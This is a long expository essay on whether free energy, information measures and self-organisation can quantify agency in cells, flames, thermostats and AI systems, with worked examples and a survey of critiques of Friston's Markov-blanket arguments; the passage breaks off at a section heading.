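# Free energy, information and self-organisation: can they measure agency in living and artificial systems?

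## Order, information and what a measure of agency must do

Agency is the capacity of a system to act on its surroundings in pursuit of some end. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in people, whose ends come with beliefs and intentions. Over the past two decades, some physicists, neuroscientists and biologists have instead looked for a definition based on how organised systems persist and the information they hold about their surroundings. If such a definition worked, it would apply to cells, animals and machines, and it might allow agency to be measured numerically.

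Three groups have made very general proposals of this kind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, a statistical quantity that roughly reflects how poorly a model accounts for what the system senses. Chris Fields, a physicist, and Michael Levin, a biologist, extend that principle to every scale of organisation and claim that agency comes in degrees and is present even in cells and smaller systems. Giulio Ruffini and Francesca Castaldo define an agent as a system with one part that models, one that sets an objective and one that plans. They claim that success at controlling something is evidence of a compressed model of it.

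None of this is settled science. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, which Friston co-supervised, Da Costa (2023) recalls that the free-energy principle at first looked to him like a physicist's intuition that still needed rigorous foundations. He then set out to supply them.

### Order that needs a supply

A system self-organises when interactions among its parts create or maintain order, without an outside controller arranging them. In a candle flame, for example, heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the wax vaporises and burns, supplying the heat that melts more wax. Hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below, which gives the flame its pointed shape. The gas in the flame is replaced within a fraction of a second, yet the shape lasts for hours, and the flame straightens again after a draught bends it.

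A living cell also keeps its form while matter passes through it, but it does far more to maintain itself. It builds the membrane that holds it together, the enzymes that build the membrane, and copies of the genes from which it makes the enzymes. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "constraint closure" for such circular processes, in which a system uses energy to build constraints that steer further energy into useful work. A flame arguably does this to a small degree, since its own heat maintains its fuel supply, and this is one reason the line between flame and cell is hard to draw in physical terms.

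In *What is Life?*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944) asked how an organism delays reaching thermodynamic equilibrium for so long, a question that most of this literature takes up. Equilibrium is the state of maximum entropy, in which nothing observable happens any more. A body left to itself reaches it as temperatures even out and reactions stop. Schrödinger used entropy in its statistical sense, k log D, where k is Boltzmann's constant and D measures the disorder of the atoms. Every process in an organism adds to its entropy, so an organism whose entropy stays low and steady must be shedding it as fast as it produces it. On his account, animals do this by eating highly ordered matter and returning it in a degraded form, which he called feeding on "negative entropy".

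Physicists objected to the phrase "negative entropy", and Schrödinger wrote in a later note that for an audience of physicists he would have talked about free energy instead. He also accepted a criticism from a colleague, F. Simon, that the argument could not explain why people eat organic compounds and not charcoal, since coal together with the oxygen to burn it is also very well ordered in the physicist's sense. Schrödinger conceded that the energy content of food does matter, partly because the body gets rid of its surplus entropy by giving off heat.

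This describes the budget an organism has to balance, but not how order could arise in matter that had none. Ilya Prigogine won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry largely for his answer. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release for the award, *Order from disorder led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), he extended thermodynamics to systems far from equilibrium and showed that a different kind of ordered structure can exist there. Prigogine called these structures dissipative. Unlike a crystal, which can last indefinitely in isolation, they exist only in exchange with their surroundings. The standard example is a thin layer of liquid heated from below, which begins to circulate in regular hexagonal cells past a certain temperature. The cells disappear when the heating stops.

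So a flow of energy can hold matter in an ordered state that it would lose at equilibrium. This answers Schrödinger's question well, but it is much too broad to identify agency, because it applies to a heated pan of oil as well as to a bacterium.

### Five quantities

Most of these authors turn to information to find what the bacterium has that the pan lacks. Five quantities recur, and one example can illustrate four of them. Suppose a bacterium swims through water in which one patch in four is rich in sugar and the rest are poor.

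Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of an event under a given model, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A rich patch has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, and a poor one −log₂(3/4) = 0.42 bits. The value depends on the model, so an observer who wrongly expected rich and poor patches to be equally common would put both at 1 bit.

Shannon entropy, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average surprisal:

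H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy for the sugar patches is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42 = 0.81 bits. With two possible outcomes, entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches only when the outcomes are equally likely.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. Give the bacterium a receptor that reads the patch correctly nine times in ten. It will read "rich" 30% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), so the entropy of its readings is 0.88 bits. Once the true state of the patch is fixed, only the receptor's errors remain uncertain, and they contribute 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.41 bits, is the mutual information between receptor and patch, about half of what there is to know. Note that nothing in the formula refers to use. A speck of dye on the cell wall that changed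 colour with the same reliability would also carry 0.41 bits about the sugar, though it did nothing for the cell.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Chen and Prokopenko describe the divergence as the information lost by using q to model the real distribution p. The observer who expects equal numbers of rich and poor patches loses 1/4 × log₂(1/2) + 3/4 × log₂(3/2) = 0.19 bits per patch. The divergence is zero when the model is exact. It is also asymmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.21 bits.

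All four quantities need probabilities, and therefore a population of cases, but Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A short loop prints them, and the only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A string of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs. Between these extremes, the complexity of a random string is typically close to the Shannon entropy of its source. For example, a record of ten thousand sugar patches, each rich with probability 1/4 independently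 of the others, has a complexity of about 10,000 × 0.81, or 8,100 bits.

Shannon entropy describes a source of messages, whereas Kolmogorov complexity describes an individual message. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but each message can be as complex as one likes, even a whole novel. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore of obvious interest to someone who has a recording of one cell's life and no population of identical cells to average over.

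The human genome is a short description that produces a long output. De Domenico (2025) calculates in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* that human DNA, with 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, can hold 6 billion bits, which is under a gigabyte. A table recording whether each pair of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons is connected would need about 10²² bits. The genome is too small to contain this wiring diagram, so it holds rules for growing one, and chance events in development determine much of the detail.

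Kolmogorov complexity has two awkward properties. First, no program can compute it for every string. One can search for shorter and shorter descriptions, but in general nobody can tell whether the latest is close to the shortest. In practice, people compress the string with a program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as an estimate. Second, the value depends on the programming language. The difference between two languages is bounded, because a program in one can run in the other with the help of a compiler, which adds a fixed number of bits. This constant matters little for long strings but may be larger than the complexity of short ones.

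### Two meanings of free energy

In thermodynamics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available for work. At constant temperature and volume, it is U − TS, internal energy minus temperature times entropy, in joules. Schrödinger said he would have discussed this quantity with physicists. Candle wax and oxygen have more of it than their combustion products.

Variational free energy belongs to statistics. It scores a guess about hidden causes, given an observation and a generative model, that is, a joint probability distribution over observations and causes. Suppose that the bacterium's receptor has just read "rich". A correct generative model assigns probability 0.225 to a rich patch with this reading and 0.075 to a poor patch with this reading. Let the guess q be even odds between rich and poor. The variational free energy is the average, under q, of log₂(q/p):

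0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.225) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.075) = 1.94 bits

The surprisal of the reading is −log₂(0.3) = 1.74 bits. The free energy is about 0.2 bits higher, and this excess is the divergence between the even-odds guess and the correct odds, which are three to one in favour of a rich patch. The excess shrinks to zero as the guess approaches the correct odds. Variational free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, which is useful because surprisal is often too hard to compute in realistic models.

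That calculation involves neither temperature nor joules. Variational and thermodynamic free energy share a name because both expressions subtract an entropy term from something called an energy, but Chen and Prokopenko warn that the two quantities do not align. A bacterium uses thermodynamic free energy when it lowers its variational free energy by reading its surroundings better.

The only firm conversion between bits and joules is a lower limit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) derives the minimum in one line. When a memory that is equally likely to be in either of two states is reset to a known one, its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, so at temperature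 T the memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin) that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. For wiping a memory with the capacity of the human genome, the minimum is still only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.

Experiments support the bound. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) used a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells as a one-bit memory and measured the heat that each erasure released. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell towards Landauer's value and levelled off there. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test on tiny magnets that agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

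Landauer's bound does not convert variational free energy into joules. The bound applies to operations that destroy information about their inputs, as *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains, and a computation in which each output comes from a unique input could in principle dissipate almost no energy. We therefore cannot infer how many bits a system erased from how well a model fits. Chen and Prokopenko acknowledge a suggestion that simpler internal models need less energy, but they add that the free-energy formalism never expresses this link as a ratio of information gained to energy used.

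### The tests

None of these quantities is a measure of agency as it stands, because they apply to anything with states and probabilities. For example, Chen and Prokopenko took the Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, and treated each atom in the lattice as an agent with sensors and actuators. They then calculated each atom's variational free energy and its empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later observations. Empowerment was highest when the atoms were strongly coupled. Their purpose was to compare the measures, and the result does not imply that magnets have goals, so a positive score on such a measure cannot be enough to establish agency.

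A proposed measure should first find the boundary of the system, or at least justify the one it uses. For a candle flame, the mutual information between inside and outside changes depending on whether the rising air and the melted wax count as part of the flame. If the analyst draws the boundary by hand, the score partly reflects that choice. Friston's group formalises the boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes the inside statistically independent of the outside once those states are known.

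A measure of agency should also distinguish agents from other things that persist. Crystals, flames and the hexagonal convection cells in a heated pan of liquid all persist, some for much longer than a bacterium.

A measure of agency should also allow degrees, so that it can capture the difference between a bacterium and a dog. This makes it harder to separate agents from non-agents, since a continuous scale will tend to give a flame a small positive score. Defenders of such a measure then need to either justify a zero point that excludes flames or explain why we should accept that flames are very slightly agents.

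The measure must also be computable from data that someone could collect. Exact Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Entropies can be impractical to estimate. For example, twenty on–off variables have over a million joint states, and estimating a probability for each takes a great many observations.

Finally, the result should not depend on arbitrary choices by the observer. Somebody who records sugar concentration at two levels will find at most 1 bit of entropy, and somebody who records 1,024 levels may find 10. Some dependence of this sort is harmless. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but a fixed rule converts one into the other and both scales rank hot things above cold ones. The dependence is damaging when a measure ranks the thermostat above the bacterium under one choice of variables and below it under another, with no reason to prefer either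 choice. This requirement can conflict with computability. For example, replacing the length of the shortest program with the size of a gzip file makes the measure computable but also makes it depend on gzip.

### Five systems to try them on

The candle flame is the first test case. It sustains itself and recovers from small disturbances, but hardly anyone thinks it has goals.

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off to keep the room near a set temperature. It is a regulator, a system that keeps some variable of another system within limits. Unlike the flame, it has something that looks like a goal, but a person chose the goal, and the thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence.

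A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient by running in a fairly straight line, then tumbling and setting off in a random direction. It compares the present sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. On average it drifts towards the sugar, which it then uses to rebuild the machinery that got it there. Most people intuitively think that agency, if only a little of it, begins around this point.

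The fourth system is a language model, a large program with fixed numerical parameters, answering one prompt. Given some text, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment. Software picks a fragment and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each fragment affects the ones that follow, so there is a small loop from output back to input. Nothing outside the text changes during this process.

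The last system is the same model, with the same parameters, in a loop with tools and memory. Software executes some of the model's output as commands (to search the web, edit a file or run a program), returns the results to the model as new input, and keeps notes from one session to the next. If a measure gives this system a higher score than the model giving a single answer, the difference must come from the loop, the tools and the memory. A measure computed only from the parameters would give both the same score.

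## The free-energy principle: from a boundary to inference

The free-energy principle starts from a system that an observer can tell apart from its surroundings, and ends with the claim that the observer may describe the inside of that system as holding beliefs about the outside. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) set out the steps in between in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They assume that things exist and ask what those things must do, whereas biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist.

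They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it with the principle of least action in mechanics, which physicists can use to compute a ball's path, though it gives no instructions for throwing one. On their account, an experiment could refute a specific model built with the free-energy principle, such as a model of how a bacterium senses sugar, but not the principle itself as a piece of mathematics.

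### A system that settles into a pattern

The derivation begins with a standard equation for things that move partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The state x is a list of numbers describing both the thing and its surroundings. The function f, called the flow, determines how fast and in what direction the state tends to move, and ω is random noise with covariance 2Γ. The noise represents influences that change too fast to track, such as water molecules hitting a cell. Friston and colleagues assume it is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next.

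Suppose we release a million copies of the system from different starting points. The copies spread out, and in some systems their distribution eventually stops changing, although each copy keeps moving. This distribution, p(x), is called the steady-state density. The principle assumes that one exists, on the grounds that anything that lasts for some time must have a density that stays the same during that time. The system's characteristic states are those with high probability under p(x).

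Write φ(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprisal of a state. A standard result from statistical physics splits the flow into parts:

f(x) = −Γ∇φ(x) + Q∇φ(x) − Λ(x)

The term with Γ moves the state down the gradient of surprisal, towards more probable states, and counteracts the spreading caused by the noise. The term with Q, an antisymmetric matrix, is the solenoidal flow, which carries the state along contours of equal probability and keeps the system out of equilibrium. Λ is a correction that is zero when Γ and Q are constant.

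Every system with a steady state tends to move towards its most probable states, which can be described as minimising surprisal. This is a weak claim, because the steady-state density only describes where the system spends its time. Even a marble in a continually shaken bowl of syrup satisfies it. A stronger claim requires dividing the system into an inside and an outside.

### The blanket

The Markov blanket, the statistical screen between inside and outside, comes from the study of probabilistic networks. Suppose that rain wets a pavement and people slip on wet pavements. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained does not change the odds that someone slips, so the pavement is a blanket between the rain and the slipping. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the term for networks of this kind. If such a network has no loops, its diagram shows each variable's blanket,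 which consists of the variable's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

Friston divides x into external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ, and the sensory and active states together form the blanket. External states may not directly influence active or internal states, and internal states may not directly influence sensory or external ones. In Friston and colleagues' picture of a cell, the surface is sensory, the protein filaments beneath it that move the surface are active, and the rest of the interior is internal. The blanket condition is

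p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

The rules in that paragraph describe influence between variables, but the condition is about statistical dependence, and much of the technical dispute is about the difference between them. The matrix J, which contains the first derivatives of the flow, shows which variables influence which. The matrix H, which contains the second derivatives of φ, shows statistical dependence, and a zero in H means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. When Γ and Q are constant, J = (Q − Γ)H.

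Each entry of J is therefore a sum of products, which can be zero either because every product is zero or because non-zero products cancel. Friston and colleagues define "sparse coupling" as the case in which every product is zero, and they set cancellation aside as an edge case. Under that definition, an absence of influence immediately implies conditional independence. It matters a lot whether cancellation really is an edge case.

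### From the blanket to beliefs

For each sensory state s there is a distribution over external states, p(η | s), and a most likely internal state. If different sensory states have different most likely internal states, each of these internal states can label a distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues write the labelled distribution as q(η) and call it a Bayesian belief. The length of a thermometer's mercury column labels a distribution over room temperatures in the same sense, so the term does not imply that a system has opinions.

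Let π stand for all the states of the thing itself (s, a and μ). The steady-state density, read as p(η)p(π | η), serves as the generative model, and the variational free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p(η) − ln p(π | η)]

where E_q is an average over the belief. We can group the terms in two ways:

F = D(q(η) ‖ p(η)) − E_q[ln p(π | η)]

F = D(q(η) ‖ p(η | π)) − ln p(π)

In the upper line, the divergence is the complexity, which measures how far the belief departs from what was probable before any sensing. The average that follows it is the accuracy, which measures how well the belief accounts for the thing's states. Minimising F means trading complexity against accuracy. The lower line gives the bound on surprisal from the previous section. Here the divergence is zero, because Friston and colleagues define q as the true conditional distribution. F therefore equals the surprisal of π, and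 we can put it into the flow:

flow of (a, μ) = (Q − Γ)∇F

again leaving out the correction term. Internal states then look as if they were fitting beliefs to sensory data, and active states look as if they were bringing about the sensory data that the beliefs predict. This joint reading of perception and action is active inference. (For whole plans, the same authors use a related score called expected free energy.)

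The set-up is symmetric. Friston and colleagues note that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external", along with "sensory" and "active", and describe the surroundings as tracking the thing. If this kind of inference were enough for agency, the water around a bacterium would be an agent too.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy system has one variable of each kind, each measured as a departure from its average. For a bacterium, η could be the sugar just outside the cell, s the activity of a receptor, a the state of the motor and μ the level of some chemical inside.

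dη/dt = −0.5η + 0.5a + noise

ds/dt = 1.5η − 2.5s + a + noise

da/dt = s − 2.5a + 2μ + noise

dμ/dt = 0.5s − 1.5μ + noise

The noises are independent, and Γ is the identity matrix. The system obeys the rules on influence, since η does not appear in the equations for a and μ, and μ does not appear in those for η and s. Its steady state is Gaussian with these covariances:

| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
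| η | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| s | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a Gaussian system, H is the inverse of this table:

| | η | s | a | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| s | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| μ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The entry for η and μ is zero, so the blanket condition holds exactly. The inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.5, which amounts to 0.21 bits of mutual information, and the blanket accounts for all of it.

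Suppose the receptor reads s = 3. The external state then has mean 3 and variance 1, and the most likely internal state is 1. In general, the most likely internal state μ is s/3, so each internal state corresponds to a belief about the external state, with a mean of three times the internal state's value.

To evaluate the free energy, start with the sensory state alone. Before any sensing, η has mean 0 and variance 4, so the complexity of the belief is

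½[ln 4 + (1 + 3²)/4 − 1] = 1.44

in nats, the units that natural logarithms give (one nat is 1.44 bits). Given η, the receptor's reading has mean 0.75η and variance 0.75. The negative accuracy is the average surprisal of s = 3 under the belief:

½ ln(2π × 0.75) + 1.125/(2 × 0.75) = 1.53

The sum is 2.97 nats. This equals the surprisal of the reading, ½ ln(2π × 3) + 3²/(2 × 3), as it should when the divergence is zero. (These are probability densities, so a change in the units of s would shift the total by a constant.)

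Friston and colleagues' F also covers the active and internal states. With s held at 3 and both a and μ starting at zero, F is 7.26 nats. The flow then takes a and μ towards their most likely values, 2 and 1, where F is 4.26 nats, so the system descends its free energy by 3 nats.

This descent lowers the improbability of a and μ given the sensory state, but it does not improve the belief, which depends only on s and so has mean 3 and variance 1 throughout. In ordinary variational inference, the guess itself improves, as with the even-odds guess about the sugar patch.

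Friston and colleagues acknowledge this difference and ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely paths of the active and internal states match those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to track a hidden quantity from a noisy signal. The match to a practical filter assumes that the thing's own dynamics are very precise, with almost no noise. That seems reasonable for a large animal but much less so for a bacterium.

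### Sparse influence does not guarantee a blanket

The coefficients in the example came from choosing H and Q first and then working out the flow. Someone who chose the flow first would have been unlikely to find a blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that publications on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket. Friston's 2013 formulation defined it by the rules on influence and later ones by conditional independence, and neither definition implies the other.

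One of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples has four variables, like the system above, and obeys the same rules on influence. Every coupling that the rules allow has strength −2/3. The entry of H for the external and internal states is −0.14, so the two still have a correlation of 0.15 when both blanket states are known. The corresponding entry of J is zero only because three non-zero products (−0.14, −0.05 and +0.19) cancel. They also give a system in which the conditional independence holds but the rules on influence fail.

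Biehl and colleagues also disputed the central lemma of the 2013 argument, that there must be a belief indexed by the internal state alone such that the flow descends the resulting free energy. They constructed linear systems with no such belief. The original proof also relied on the inference that the divergence between belief and truth must be zero because its gradient is zero. This does not follow, because a quantity with zero gradient can have any constant value, and they presented a system in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large. They noted that their critique does not affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy, and that it does not show the general idea to be hopeless.

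Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations are correct but that none of them confounds the principle. They agreed that sparse influence and conditional independence are separate conditions, and said that the principle applies only where both hold, which early formulations had not made explicit. They also gave a general form for such systems, in which no solenoidal flow couples the active and internal states to the sensory and external ones. They considered the divergence's lack of an upper limit unremarkable in itself and used it to distinguish exact from approximate inference.

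This reply makes the mathematics work by narrowing the 2013 claim, which covered anything with a certain pattern of influence, to systems of a particular form.

### How narrow is the class?

With one variable of each kind and the noise fixed, the rules on influence leave twelve coefficients free. The general form in Friston, Da Costa and Parr's reply leaves only nine (seven in H and two in Q), so twelve coefficients drawn at random would have zero probability of satisfying it exactly. Cancellation is an edge case if we start from H and Q, but the normal case if we start from the flow. Starting from the flow seems closer to how a cell gets its couplings, since chemistry and evolution set reaction rates and the steady state follows from them.

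Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the question analytically for linear systems with weak coupling. To first order in the coupling strengths, the blanket condition holds. To second order, the entry of H linking outside and inside is proportional to

C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa

where C_ηs is the strength with which s influences η, and so on. So a residual dependence appears whenever a blanket state influences both sides, unless the terms happen to cancel. They found exceptions, such as weakly coupled systems in which influence runs in a one-way circle, but concluded that the conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters".

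They also worried about the restriction on solenoidal flow. Its strict form allows no solenoidal flow between any of the four groups, so influences between groups have to be symmetric. Biehl and colleagues had shown that the groups then form a chain in which sensory states cannot act directly on internal states, nor active states on external ones. This would be a serious limitation, because living things depend on asymmetric exchange with their surroundings.

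The form in Friston, Da Costa and Parr's reply is looser because it allows solenoidal flow between external and sensory states and between internal and active states. In the worked example, which uses this freedom, the motor acts on the sugar and the receptor acts on the internal chemical, with no direct influence back in either case. So the looser condition allows a realistic loop, but only with well-matched coefficients. Aguilera and colleagues added that nobody had clearly shown how this looser case connects to free-energy minimisation. The 2022 derivation is partly an attempt to show this.

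If we double the influence of s on μ in the worked example, from 0.5 to 1, the blanket condition fails, but the correlation left between η and μ is only about 0.02, which hardly any experiment on a cell could detect. One could therefore reasonably respond that real systems have approximate blankets and that these are good enough. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on a critical paper by Raja and colleagues, takes roughly this position. Raja and colleagues had argued that the principle requires a Markov blanket and that some interesting systems lack one. The comment accepts the logic but rejects the second premise, citing work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

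That work uses "soft" blankets, which leak, and grades them with an index that is zero only for a strict blanket. I think this reply proves less than it seems to.

If nearly every large collection of variables has a soft blanket somewhere, having one does little to distinguish cells, animals or anything else from other systems.

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), a comment on Aguilera and colleagues' paper, offers a more physical reason for optimism. It derives the conditions under which sparse influence leads to conditional independence, which depend on the form of the solenoidal flow. Systems that are spread out in space and whose parts affect only their neighbours may tend to meet these conditions. A cell is arguably such a system, but a brain with long-range connections or a company whose staff all use email fits the description less well.

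The most important repair defines the blanket over paths instead of states. Da Costa writes that the proper boundary is now a Markov blanket over trajectories, meaning that the histories of the inside and the outside are independent given the history of the blanket and the starting states. Sparse influence alone guarantees this, because the probability of a complete history is a product of factors, one for each group of variables, and under the rules on influence no factor contains both η and μ. Biehl and colleagues' counterexample has a valid blanket in this sense.

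The change removes the simple link between a present sensory state and a present belief, because the relevant evidence is now a whole history. Under the "sparse coupling conjecture", a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in systems with enough dimensions and nonlinearity. Proving this would restore the link, but Da Costa reports only partial demonstrations.

### Whose belief is it?

Even if the blanket holds exactly, there is still a question about where the belief is. Newer versions of the principle attribute it to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of to the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version. They object that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket states, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states.

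The difference is large in the worked example. When s = 3, the most likely μ is 1, but the actual μ varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.82. The mean of a belief decoded from the actual μ would therefore vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 2.4, although the belief's own standard deviation is only 1. If μ were 2, which is not unusual, the decoded mean would be 6, and the free energy of the sensory state would be 7.47 nats instead of 2.97. In this system the receptor is a better guide to the sugar than the interior is. An observer who knew only s would be left with a variance of 1 for the sugar, compared with 3 for an observer who knew only μ.

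Aguilera and colleagues raise a related objection about change over time. The derivation concerns the average flow at a given blanket state, but some presentations treat this flow as the rate at which the most likely state changes. In the worked example, with s = 3 and a = 2, the average flow of the external state is −0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. But the most likely external state always equals s, so it moves as s does, at −1 on average, plus noise. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated small systems, the trajectory computed from the average flow drifted away from the true one like a random walk. They found that, to first order in weak coupling, the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

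Proponents have answered that the inference appears only on average, much as a brain's response to a stimulus becomes visible when neuroscientists average many recordings. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which may be true but tells us little about what a given organism will do next. The comparison seems fair to me as a point about prediction, though averages can still be worth measuring.

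Putting the replies together, the reading of a system's states as beliefs currently needs these assumptions:

- The system follows a random dynamical equation of the kind above, with independent noise on each group of states, and it has a steady-state density over the period of interest.
- Influence is sparse: nothing passes directly between inside and outside, from external to active states, or from internal to sensory states.
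- No solenoidal flow couples the active and internal states to the sensory and external ones, and the solenoidal flow on each side does not depend on states beyond the blanket.
- The most likely internal state identifies the belief uniquely. Friston and colleagues say that this limits the straightforward use of the principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. (Equal numbers are enough in the linear example.)
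- The claim concerns most likely states and paths, and it describes individual behaviour well only when the thing's own noise is small.

The path-based version does not require a steady state. Its recent forms start from a maximum-entropy argument and impose boundaries as constraints (Possati, 2025, *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*), so someone still has to specify the boundaries.

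### A tool or a real boundary?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature conflates two uses of the Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientist's model. It is used to identify which variables carry no further information once others are known, and it helps with computation. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism or a mind.

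They link these to different research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a probabilistic model to study a system, or hypothesises that a brain uses one to estimate the state of its surroundings. In "inference within a model", the system is itself a model of its environment, and the blanket is its physical boundary. Authors have used blankets in this second way to settle where minds end, and even to support the Gaia hypothesis about the Earth's climate.

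Bruineberg and colleagues present a dilemma. Pearl blankets are mathematically well founded but have no consequences for metaphysics. Friston blankets would have such consequences, but only with further premises, and the metaphysical conclusions then come from those premises rather than from the mathematics to which they are attributed.

The worked example supports them. Its inside and outside are independent given s and a together, but also given either one alone. The same covariances are therefore consistent with a boundary at the receptor, with the motor inside, or a boundary at the motor, with the receptor outside. The rules on influence can exclude some of these choices, but those rules depend on which variables and timescale the modeller chose.

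Friston's own writings give some support to both views. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) assumes that for something to exist, it must have internal states that are statistically separable from external ones. It applies this at every scale, with blankets around parts of cells, cells, brains and planets, each made of the blankets of smaller things. That sounds like a claim about the world. The 2022 derivation, by contrast, offers a general description of "things" defined in a particular way, which is close to the modelling view. It also takes sparse influence between inside and outside as a necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist.

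A defender could reply that many definitions in physics are justified by their usefulness, and that nobody demands a separate metaphysical argument for the centre of mass. This is a good defence of the blanket as a tool, but a defender who makes it accepts Bruineberg and colleagues' main point, since the usefulness of a definition has to be shown case by case. Claiming that a particular blanket is the edge of an agent would require evidence that dividing the variables this way predicts or explains more than the alternatives do.

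### Blankets by degrees

Possati proposes replacing the all-or-nothing blanket with a "Markov blanket density", a number between 0 and 1 at every point in space that measures how far internal and external states are conditionally independent given a local blanket. On his account, the free-energy principle holds in some places and fails in others, and agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they are more strongly coupled to their surroundings and can learn more from them.

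A graded measure fits the evidence from linear systems, where exact blankets are rare and approximate ones are common. It would also remove the need to decide whether a leaky boundary counts as a boundary. Conditional mutual information is a simple measure of this kind. It is zero for the worked example and 0.017 bits for Biehl and colleagues' counterexample.

The standard theory requires inside and outside to be conditionally independent given the blanket, which corresponds to a density of 1, the top of Possati's scale. Possati holds that at this density no inferential coupling is possible and free energy becomes ill-defined or vacuous. But in the worked example, inside and outside are fully independent given the blanket and still share 0.21 bits through it, and both the belief and its free energy have definite values. A measure of coupling would therefore have to track the information that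 passes through the blanket as well as any that bypasses it.

Possati also makes the density relative to an observer and a scale of observation. This is probably unavoidable, but two observers who describe the same bacterium with different variables may therefore disagree about how sharply it is bounded.

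## What separates an agent from any other persistent thing

A marble in a shaken bowl of syrup tends towards its most probable states, and so does a person. A description that fits both cannot, without some addition, pick out agents. The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, presses this objection against the free-energy principle. She argues that it reduces the autonomy of living things to a kind of stability that pendulums and people share. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

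- A thing exists for as long as certain variables stay within limits characteristic of it. (For a mammal, these would include body temperature and blood sugar.)
- In statistical terms, staying within those limits amounts to keeping surprisal low.
- Keeping surprisal low is what makes a system an agent.
- A pendulum stays within its limits, since it returns to rest after a push.

It follows that a pendulum is an agent. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whom Nave discusses, more or less accepted this. He held that a pendulum selects its resting point in the same sense that an animal learns to cope with a new environment, and that the two differ only in complexity. Nave thinks free-energy theorists have two possible responses, both bad. One is instrumentalism, which treats talk of a system's goals as a convenient way to describe it. The other, which she calls "mathematically-motivated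 animism", is to accept that the pendulum has real goals.

Nave rejects the premise about existence, because an organism keeps replacing its material and would fall apart if it stopped. Friston's group gives up the premise that low surprisal is enough for agency. They still apply the general description to everything that persists, but look for a narrower class of agents within it.

### Kinds of particle

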